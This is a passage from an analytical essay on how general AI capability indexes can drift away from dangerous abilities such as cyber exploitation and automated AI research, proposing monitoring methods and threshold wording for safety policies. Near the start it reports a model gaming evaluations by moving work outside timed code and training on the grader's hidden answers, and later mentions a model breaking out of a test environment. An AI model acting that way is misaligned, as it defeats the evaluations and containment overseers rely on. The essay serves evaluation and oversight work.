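Passing these tasks does not show that a model can do research, because real research problems are longer and less clearly defined. The suite had also become too easy to rule that ability out. The model cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before on these tasks. It moved work outside the timed part of a program, and it trained a forecasting model on the grader's hidden answers. Anthropic excluded those runs.

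Anthropic then based its decision mainly on experience of using the model. Staff had worked with early versions since February 24, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination, judged that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic concedes that outsiders will find it hard to see the basis for this judgement, because the model does so well on any task defined precisely enough to be a formal test.

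The system card instead gives examples of the model's weaknesses. In one session, the user kept finding factual errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, even after asking twice for a fact-check. In another, the model finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. The company suspected that follow-up conversations would lower these numbers, as they had for the previous model, but it did not hold any. If the 18 were a random sample, one yes would be consistent with a true share from almost zero to about 27%. The survey asked about a less demanding ability than the threshold requires,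 since a model that cannot replace a new recruit cannot replace the whole staff. But it is weaker evidence about whether a model with serious weaknesses could still speed up everyone else's work.

External testers found a large improvement on one unpublished machine-learning problem, where Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights and Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. They estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to work out, test and implement what Mythos Preview had found. They also warned that solutions to this problem were unusually easy to check, which may make it easier to automate than most research.

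### Did AI cause the jump?

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but said it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. To reach that conclusion, it had to explain why the AECI had started rising faster.

Anthropic's most direct evidence was that people had made the advances behind the jump. It interviewed the staff involved, who said that the models of the time had given no significant help. Anthropic admits that this is the evidence it can least support in public, because the details would reveal its research, though it told external reviewers more. Interviews are a good way to learn who had an important idea, but they are less reliable for judging how much AI had sped up the many small tasks around it.

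Anthropic also pointed out that the index is backward-looking. Mythos Preview's score reflects work that earlier models assisted, so any acceleration in that work would be evidence about those models. This is a fair point, but it also limits the AECI's use in ruling out acceleration, because a steady trend up to a model's release cannot show how much that model will speed up research once people start using it.

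A survey of technical staff put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold, compared with having no AI help. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of progress, partly because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If progress grows as a fixed power k of productivity, a 40-fold gain that doubles progress implies

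40^k = 2, so k ≈ 0.19.

A fourfold gain then multiplies the pace of progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3. If k were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace and cross the threshold. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the value of k, which the system card does not give. This exponent is applied to people's estimates of their own productivity.

Finally, staff had credited the model with several major discoveries in its first weeks. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person came up with. The company notes that checking only positive claims introduces some bias.

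METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low. METR considered Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence. The review does not apply to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic relied on another small staff survey for that model, when its task suite and index could rule out even less.

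### Three readings of one model

How unusual Mythos Preview looked also depended on which index people used.

| Index | Baseline | Mythos Preview's position |
|---|---|---|
| Public ECI | Leading models from all companies | About on trend |
| AECI | Anthropic's earlier models | About 5 months ahead |
| Cyber-ECI | Cyber scores since early 2025 | About 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13) |

The ECI reading comes from outside estimates, and a check on the next model is consistent with it. Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, came out in June 2026 and scored 162.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, scored 153.3. Epoch AI has estimated recent progress at 14 to 15.5 points a year. Starting from GPT-5.2's score, a leading model released in June would score 160 or 161 at that rate. If GPT-5.2 was on trend, Fable 5 was only a month or two ahead, well within the margin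 of error.

The ECI and AECI readings can both be right. If Anthropic had been slightly behind its competitors and caught up, its trend would bend upward while the industry's stayed straight. The two indexes also contain different benchmarks, which could produce the same disagreement.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into the Cyber-ECI, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. Epoch AI collected the scores from company reports, public leaderboards and the UK AI Security Institute, and read some off published charts. It also corrected for tasks that no model could complete. For instance, ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of the benchmark's flaws could give an attacker full control, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. Any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

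Epoch AI scored two versions of Mythos Preview separately. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint, saved before training finished, and its cyber abilities were very close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. This explains part of a public argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated, since people who called the two companies' models equal were often comparing GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint. Several older benchmarks were also nearly saturated and could not show the difference.

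The April version's lead looks larger on the Cyber-ECI than on the AECI, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude that its hacking ability is pulling ahead of its general capability. The two leads are also hard to compare because the AECI compares the model with other Anthropic models, while the Cyber-ECI compares it with the whole field.

The Cyber-ECI also provides little evidence about a model's ability to find flaws, which an attacker has to do before exploiting them. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it looked at real discoveries. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl,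 a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area was probably in judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms.

### A small gap in AECI and a large one in exploits

Anthropic's tests show how much a dangerous ability can change over a few index points. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives AECI scores for three models on the same set of evaluations. It also reports how often each model built a full working exploit for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's defences removed. For ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's engine, it reports how many of 16 exploitation steps each model completed on average.

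| Model | AECI | Full Firefox exploits | ExploitBench steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 1.2% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 8.8% | 5.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 70.8% | 9.6 |

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are 2.8 AECI points apart, or about two and a half months of ordinary progress, but Mythos Preview succeeded eight times as often on the Firefox test. A steep but stable relation between AECI and success on that test would fit Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview well enough, so the apparent decoupling may not be real. On a logistic scale, each AECI point between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 brought slightly more improvement on the test than each point between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

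A steep relation between AECI and exploit success still makes it very hard to set a trigger. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview's AECI is nearly 7 points wide, which is more than the gap of about 4 points between a model that almost never built a working Firefox exploit and one that usually did.

### What Anthropic used the AECI for afterwards

With Opus 4.8, Anthropic returned to using the AECI as rule-out evidence, in a more ambitious way. It reasoned that the earlier determination still applied because the model scored below Mythos Preview and did not advance the company's frontier. Anthropic based the new score on 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25 and did not repeat the staff survey, though it collected examples of failures from about 5,600 sessions. This argument assumes that a model with a lower general score is also worse at automating research, which might not be true of a model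 trained specifically for research work.

Mythos 5 advanced the frontier, with an AECI of 161.3, so Anthropic assessed it directly. The company argued that if Mythos Preview had marked the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the old trend. Mythos 5 was about as far above the trend as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic took as evidence against such an acceleration.

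The argument is sensible, but nine weeks is too short for a strong test. The AECI would have risen about 2.4 points between the two releases at the old pace, and about 4.7 at double that pace. It actually rose 2.4, matching the old trend, but the 95% interval for Mythos 5 extends about 4 points either way. Some of the error probably affects both models equally, so the difference may be more precise than either score. Even so, an acceleration that started slowly could easily go unnoticed.

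METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. In the passage Anthropic quotes, METR said its results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance and that the model was probably unable to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR could not use those tasks to put an upper bound on the model's abilities, and said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

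Claude Opus 5 then scored 162.1, nominally the highest AECI so far but statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's score. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier model, which left the slope ratio unchanged. Anthropic did not think the score showed further acceleration, but called the evidence inconclusive because earlier Opus models had been on the old trend and Opus 5 was above it.

Opus 5 is also a clearer example of decoupling than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not deliberately trained it on cybersecurity tasks and found it generally weaker at them than Mythos 5, although their AECI scores were nearly equal. A company that used the AECI to predict hacking ability would have overestimated Opus 5 or underestimated Mythos 5. The two models also differed on research tasks. Opus 5 did better on a hard version of the model-training speedup task, with a 14-fold gain against 8-fold for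 Mythos 5, but worse at writing a compiler.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report covering the period to mid-July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' research ability. Anthropic still judged that AI was speeding up its research but not doubling its pace, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

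The report also described Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic was using internally. Its AECI was about 1.5 points higher than before, which is little more than a month of progress. Mowshowitz contrasts this with CoBench, a newer test in which models try to find the root cause of problems Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

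Mythos 5 therefore did worse than Mythos Preview on CoBench despite its higher AECI. The result is more surprising because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which should have favoured the other models. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research without giving it the full range of general skills. If so, Model 2 is the kind of model a general index is most likely to underrate for this threshold.

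Mowshowitz agrees that no current Claude model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, but thinks it is more useful to ask how close the models are to doing so. He also expects companies to reword a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He would like them to keep to the original wording, even if doing so has drawbacks.

In September, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low for Mythos 5.1 because it judged that the model remained well below its human researchers and engineers. The company has kept using the AECI for other purposes. In December, Kaplan cited it to show how much models with the same pretraining loss can differ in capability.

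## Monitoring whether an index still tracks a dangerous ability

Anthropic could tell that Claude Opus 5 was weaker at hacking than its AECI score suggested only because it had also tested the model's hacking directly. Anyone who relies on a general index needs to compare it with direct tests of the dangerous ability for every important model, and the six steps below make this routine.

### Step 1: Keep a panel of models tested both ways

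The panel is a set of models with both an index score and a result on a direct test of the dangerous ability. It has to include models that score below the trigger, because a company that directly tests only the models above the trigger will never learn which models below it have the ability.

Public data are too sparse to monitor whether an index still tracks a dangerous ability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected records on 62 models up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, and none of the 35 open-weight models had a time horizon.

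Whoever runs the panel must test every model with the same token budget, tools, number of attempts and safeguard settings. The index score should come from comparable settings. On version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on low effort and 58 on maximum effort, a gap large enough to obscure any residual.

The panel should also include a few old open-weight models, as Costa recommends, because nobody can retire or alter a downloaded copy. If an unchanged model's score moves by more than ordinary noise, the test has changed. These reference models should span the range of ability. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) shows why the strongest model makes a poor reference in head-to-head comparisons. Its strongest model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts did not show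 how the others differed.

### Step 2: Refit the relation, but keep the old line

Evaluators should refit the line h = a + b·s + e from the miss-rate model after each release and use it to set the next trigger. But they should judge the new model against the old line, because a refitted line shifts towards the new model and understates that model's residual.

Evaluators should choose the scale before looking at the results. Costa compared six models' scores on the MMLU benchmark and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 on a log-odds scale, 1.31 on raw percentages and 1.98 on logarithms, so the spacing between models barely changed or nearly doubled, depending on the scale. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is a sensible default for success rates because it allows for the floor at 0% and the ceiling at 100%.

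### Step 3: Chart the residuals and set an alarm

Factories watch for faulty machines with control charts. The simplest kind plots each measurement and sounds an alarm when one falls outside a limit, often three standard deviations from the expected value. That works well for a sudden large fault but is slow to catch a modest, lasting shift. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses instead:

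C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + e_t − k)

Here e_t is the newest model's residual and k is an allowance for noise, usually half the shift you want to detect. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm triggers when it passes a level chosen in advance.

In the constructed example from earlier, a = 0, b = 1 and σ = 4, the dangerous level is 150, and the trigger is 143.4. To catch a lasting shift of 4 points, the company sets k at 2 and the alarm level at 8. It then tests each of the next eight models directly.

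| Model | Index score | Direct test | Residual | CUSUM | Correlation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 112 | +2 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 116 | 113 | −3 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 121 | 122 | +1 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 127 | 125 | −2 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 132 | 134 | +2 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 136 | 142 | +6 | 4 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 140 | 147 | +7 | 9 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 143 | 152 | +9 | 16 | 0.98 |

The CUSUM alarm fires at model 7. An alarm set at two standard deviations (8 points) fires at model 8, and one set at the usual three (12 points) never fires. Model 8 is past the dangerous level, although its index score is still below the trigger. Meanwhile, the correlation has risen slightly. If the company had refitted the line to all eight models, model 8's residual would have been about 2 points instead of 9.

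Raising the CUSUM's alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection. At a level of 8, it gives a false alarm about once in 40 models and takes four or five models on average to catch a lasting 4-point shift. At a level of 12, it gives a false alarm about once in 120 models but takes six or seven to catch the same shift. For a company that releases eight models a year, a level of 8 would give about one false alarm every five years, which seems acceptable for the earlier warning.

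When the alarm fires, the company should first repeat the direct tests to rule out a mistake. It then has to decide what changed, though eight models are too few to show this. The 5% trigger belongs at about 138, based on the refitted line, if the slope has become steeper, or at about 136 if the last three models each have 7 extra points of ability. The company should use the lower figure until it has tested more models. It also needs a separate check on the size of the residuals, since this CUSUM can miss a growing spread.

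In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its estimate of the previous November. Newer models then surpassed the projections in direct tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Both findings compare hacking ability with its earlier trend over time. General capability may have sped up as well, so they are not evidence that the two have decoupled.

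### Step 4: Look for rank reversals

A rank reversal occurs when the model with the lower index score does better on the direct test, as happened with o3 and GPT-4.5 for pretraining loss. Checking for one requires no fitted line, but most reversals between models with similar index scores are noise. With σ = 4, two models 4 index points apart will swap places about 24% of the time even if the index still tracks the ability, while two models 12 points apart will do so less than 2% of the time. A reasonable rule is to investigate any reversal across a gap of more than about 9 points, where the chance is below 5%.

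The absence of reversals is weak evidence that the index still tracks the ability. In the constructed example, all eight models are in the same order on both measures, so this check would have found nothing. Zhu (2026) met the same problem in *The Price of Intelligence*, which builds a price index for AI services that adjusts for model quality. Leaving out benchmarks that might have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but it moved the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points, compared with a headline estimate of a 0.73 log point fall. The distances between models had changed, and a trigger depends on those distances.

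### Step 5: Check that both measures still separate the newest models

If the direct test reaches its ceiling while the index keeps rising, the residuals fall and the chart looks reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can't show whether a later model is better at building exploits.

Tasks meant to be harder help only if they are harder in practice. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware.

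| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at the three lower difficulty levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, so the difficulty labels can't replace estimates based on results. The Elite tasks are still too hard to separate these two models.

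*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes one way to keep a test useful. Evaluators maintain a bank of tasks on a common difficulty scale. When the bank becomes too easy for a model, a search program combines requests with techniques that make them harder until it finds tasks the model passes about half the time. A panel of reference models then attempts the new tasks, and their results are used to place those tasks on the original scale. This process is much easier for short prompts than for a simulated company network.

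### Step 6: Re-score old models when the index changes

Exam boards have to compare students who took different papers. They put some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both papers and use the results to convert one set of scores to the other's scale. This conversion, called linking, usually has the form

θ_ref = A·θ + B,

where θ is a score on the new scale, θ_ref is the same ability on the reference scale, A corrects for a different unit and B for a different zero. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) spells out the assumption behind it: the anchors, taken together, must not have changed. For language models, a leaked question breaks that assumption, because later models may have seen the answer.

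Unlike students, who rarely take every test, models can all be given every question. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) did this, so the models themselves served as the anchors. An index user can do the same by scoring a set of old models on both versions of the index.

Suppose three models scored 120, 130 and 140 on the old version and 112, 120 and 128 on the new one. A 10-point gap on the old version is now an 8-point gap, so in the equation old score = A × new score + B, A is 1.25 and B is −20. The old trigger of 143.4 therefore becomes 130.7. Simply subtracting the average drop of 10 points would give 133.4, which is nearly 3 points too high.

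Artificial Analysis held back changes to keep its index stable through major model launches, then released version 4.2 on September 4, 2026. Its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates version 4.3 to September 7, and version 5 followed on October 27. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. With version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which is a better basis for monitoring because it keeps one continuous scale.

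Linking two versions of an index through only a few models is imprecise. Costa linked versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon using seven models tested on both, and got a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. With seven models, METR can reliably detect a change in the slope only if it is about 25% or more. Costa estimates that METR would need about 31 shared models to detect a 10% change.

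### When a test favours one group of models

Exam boards also check for differential item functioning, or DIF. A question has DIF if students from one group do better on it than equally able students from another. For example, a reading question about cricket might favour students who play the game.

Researchers have begun to apply the idea to language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that 48% of questions in a multilingual mathematics benchmark and 32% of the MMLU questions tested were unusually easy or hard in other languages compared with English. Swahili had the highest share of such questions on MMLU, so an index score in English may be a poor guide to ability in that language.

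Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions that favoured particular families of models, such as Llama or Qwen. They then rescored models on the half of each benchmark with the least DIF. Overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of near-tied pairs (models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other) swapped places, far more than with randomly chosen questions. No family gained consistently. Near-ties matter for rules that compare a new model with an old one, such as the EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models.

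Decoupling is the same phenomenon, with the exploit test as the question and training methods as the groups. If models trained in a new way do better on that test than older models with the same index score, the test has DIF, and the size of the DIF is the term c from the earlier discussion of surrogate endpoints. An exam board might delete such a question as unfair, but a safety evaluator has to keep it because it measures the difference that the index failed to predict.

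These methods work best with far more models than exist at the frontier. Zheng and Yang had results from at least 1,800 models per benchmark, and they cite work by Jiang and colleagues showing that the standard estimates can be unreliable when there are few models.

### How many models it takes

Suppose m earlier models established the relation, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting an upward shift of δ points with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of new models it must test is

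n = 1 / (δ² / (6.18·σ²) − 1/m).

With σ = 4, that gives:

| Shift in points | Relation known exactly | 20 earlier models | 10 earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | impossible | impossible |
| 3 | 11 | 25 | impossible |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 17 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

"Impossible" means that no number of new models is enough, because the old relation is too uncertain. A company with ten earlier models could not reliably detect a shift of 3 points, which was one year's drift in the earlier example and would use up nearly half of the 6.6-point guard band. The company would probably notice only after drift had used up most of the band, so it needs a wider band from the start.

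Even these figures are optimistic. They are calculated as if σ and the slope were known and models were independent, but successive models from one company share data and methods. A company can get more data by testing several checkpoints or fine-tuned versions of one model, but these provide less information than the same number of separate models.

Running the direct test more times on each model is a cheaper improvement. For a model that succeeds half the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is 14 percentage points after 12 runs and 7 after 48. More runs reduce the part of σ that comes from the direct test, but they can't make up for having too few models.

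### A live comparison: GPT-6.2 Astra and Zero Energy

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. Two weeks later, UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, the hardest of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Zero Energy had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

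The published results can't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is more dangerous than its second place suggests, because UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for only three models, all from OpenAI. The institute expects to test other companies' models in future. Claude Fable 5.2 might also solve the range every time, in which case there would be no rank reversal.

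Results on an earlier cyber range show why it would be rash to assume that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 differ in hacking ability. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete it, and AISI judged the two models' hacking abilities similar, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

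Comparing OpenAI's models with each other is not very informative. Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol in September. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. As with the Firefox exploit results, a steep relation between the index and the ability could explain the jump without any decoupling. Log-odds are also undefined at 0% and 100%, so nobody can calculate a residual.

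GPT-6.2 Astra scored another 5 points higher on the index and solved the range in all 12 runs. The success rates can't distinguish the two models, because 11 successes out of 11 are consistent with a true rate as low as 76%, and 12 out of 12 with one as low as 78%. Speed distinguishes them better. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median solution took 15.4 hours, down from 42.6, and cost $168, down from $429. The drop in cost is harder to interpret because OpenAI had also cut its prices, by 20% for most use and by 60% for input that the model had recently processed, so a token count would be a cleaner measure.

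UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration gave them extra access at the start. To test the index properly, the institute would need to run Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon on the same range with the same access and budget, and find tasks hard enough to separate the models that solve it. The range took five months to build, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute tested them.

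### Who could run the panel

Developers can start monitoring soonest. They can test models before release, turn off safeguards and say exactly which training methods changed. But each company has many of its own models to test and few from other developers, and people who report that the index has stopped tracking the ability would create expensive work for themselves.

A government institute is better placed to maintain a panel of models from different companies. UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023. Some of its results have to stay confidential because detailed tasks and transcripts could help attackers. It could still publish each model's residual in units of σ, the test conditions and whether an alarm fired, since none of these reveals how to carry out an attack.

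Outside evaluators can supply index scores and some of the direct tests. Irregular, for example, has already compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor. Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, launched in September, measures how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities, so it covers defence better than attack. Researchers also need question-by-question results to check for differential item functioning (DIF), and *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a public repository, stores these for some benchmarks.

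The most practical arrangement is probably for developers to give an institute early access to each major model, whatever its index score, and for the index publisher to re-score a fixed set of old models at every version change. The institute would set the alarm level before seeing the results, so a developer couldn't dismiss a run of high residuals by changing that level afterwards.

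## Writing thresholds that do not depend on a drifting index

In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, then just completed, of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

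Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, but it doesn't say whether an uncertain estimate counts. METR's central estimate is right at a doubling, so whether the threshold has been met depends on whether a doubling has to be proven or only not ruled out. Adding a sentence to the policy would resolve this, such as "We treat this threshold as met unless the upper end of the 90% interval is below 2."

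Anthropic must have an outsider fully review a heavily redacted Risk Report only if it concludes that a model covered by the report has crossed this threshold. The company's own reading of an unclear sentence therefore determines whether outside review is compulsory. This has been partly remedied since April 2026, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can now also request a review and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes.

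### Name the ability and fix the baseline

A threshold defined by an ability keeps its meaning when training methods change. The drawback is that words such as "significantly" can stretch.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is an example of one that depends less on a drifting index. It applies if a model can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to its footnotes, "small number" means hundreds, and the team using the model might have millions of dollars. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

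The baseline's date matters because many direct tests measure a difference between two groups. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without access to a model. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with no AI, 25% with last year's model and 30% with the new one. The new model adds 25 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 5 compared with last year's model, which a company might call insignificant. If the baseline moves forward every year, small gains can add up to a very dangerous ability without any one of them crossing the threshold.

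Whether a new model crosses the threshold shouldn't depend on whether attackers can already use the old one. If they can, a company could argue that withholding the new model achieves little, but that argument is about what to do after a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's policy separates the measurement from that decision fairly well. It requires Anthropic to acknowledge a large absolute risk in its Risk Reports even if the company adds little to it, and it requires approval from the board and the Trust for any report that relies heavily on the argument that the company adds little.

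### Let an index start a test but never excuse a model from one

Because general capability scores can stop tracking the abilities that safety thresholds depend on, a low index score is a poor reason to skip a test. Current policies differ in how much general capability determines whether a model is tested.

| Document | What starts testing or a new risk analysis | Role of general capability |
|---|---|---|
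| Anthropic, July 2026 | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model, or internal use of one that poses significantly more risk | The company judges whether the difference is significant |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | External release of a frontier model, or a major change such as publishing its weights | An unexpectedly large gain brings in minor updates too |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | First external release of a new frontier model | A small change on general benchmarks can help excuse later versions |
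| EU Code of Practice | Release of a covered model, with lighter tests at set points during development | Similar scores on light benchmarks can help exempt a model |

OpenAI's wording is closest to the rule proposed here, because a gain in general capability can add a model to the list, and new frontier models are on it regardless. Google DeepMind's rules and the EU Code both base exemptions on more than general scores, which reduces the danger. Still, the safest change to either would be to require a short, direct test of each dangerous ability before exempting a model.

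Such a change costs money, and a company that issues a minor update every week can't run a full evaluation each time. It can instead run a short automated test on each update and reserve the full evaluation for models that do well on the test or meet some other condition.

### Triggers that need no index

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that technical staff in a hypothetical government AI project report to its leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on a predefined list. Only the second of these triggers depends on a general index. The EU Code suggests a wider range of triggers for lighter tests, including elapsed time, computation used to run the model, user access, and affordances such as the tools a model can use.

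Elapsed time is the easiest of these to check. Suppose a company promises to test after every 5-point rise in the ECI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that happens about every four months, so also requiring a test every six months adds almost no work. The six-month rule takes effect only when the index stops rising, which is when the company most needs it. But it is too slow to be the only trigger, because frontier models' scores typically rise 7 points in six months.

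Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly more risk than those it has already analysed. The regular reports cover any model it uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. That last rule depends on what the company lets a model do, which an auditor can establish without knowing the model's index score.

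A hard limit can also use time instead of an index. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss a rule under which companies could use only models at least a certain number of months old for AI research. They contrast it with a freeze, which bans research use of models above a chosen capability level and so requires someone to measure that level. They also allow a second version of the time rule, in which companies may use newer models that are no more capable than their older ones. That version again requires a capability index, so a drafter who wants to avoid drift should leave it out.

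Changes in tools, token budgets and training methods should have their own triggers, because each can raise a dangerous ability without raising the general score. Incidents should have them too, because when a model breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, the company learns something about the model that its last evaluation missed. Incident reports also have to arrive quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

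Reporting should begin well before a model reaches the level at which work must stop. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a significant buffer between the reporting and stopping thresholds, and Anthropic's policy says that for automated research, earlier thresholds with lighter requirements "may be sensible".

### Margins, versions and expiry dates

A clause that uses an index should state its margin and the data behind it. The EU Code lets each company choose the margin. It would be better to set the margin from the measured spread of residuals and a stated tolerance for misses. That spread comes from very few models, and a company with too few to estimate a margin cannot justify an exemption either.

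The clause should also name the index version, the reasoning setting and the token budget. Otherwise the publisher can move a company's trigger by releasing an update. But if the version is frozen, its tests saturate as they age, and a rule based on score rises can then fail badly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Understanding AI gives scores of 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. A company that had tested GPT-4 and promised to test again after a 5-point rise would have waited for 91.4%, and would not have had to test either successor. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%.

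A frozen version therefore needs an expiry date. Ivanov estimates that open-weight models improve by 6.9 ECI points a year at a fixed pretraining loss. At that rate, after six months a limit on loss would allow models that score about 3.5 points higher, which is just over half of the 6.6-point guard band in the earlier example. Six months is a reasonable default, with earlier expiry if the publisher changes the index or a monitoring alarm goes off.

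What happens after a trigger expires matters more than the expiry date. If the trigger disappears, a company benefits from delaying the new calibration. Requiring a full test of every new model until someone sets a new trigger gives the company a reason to finish the calibration on time.

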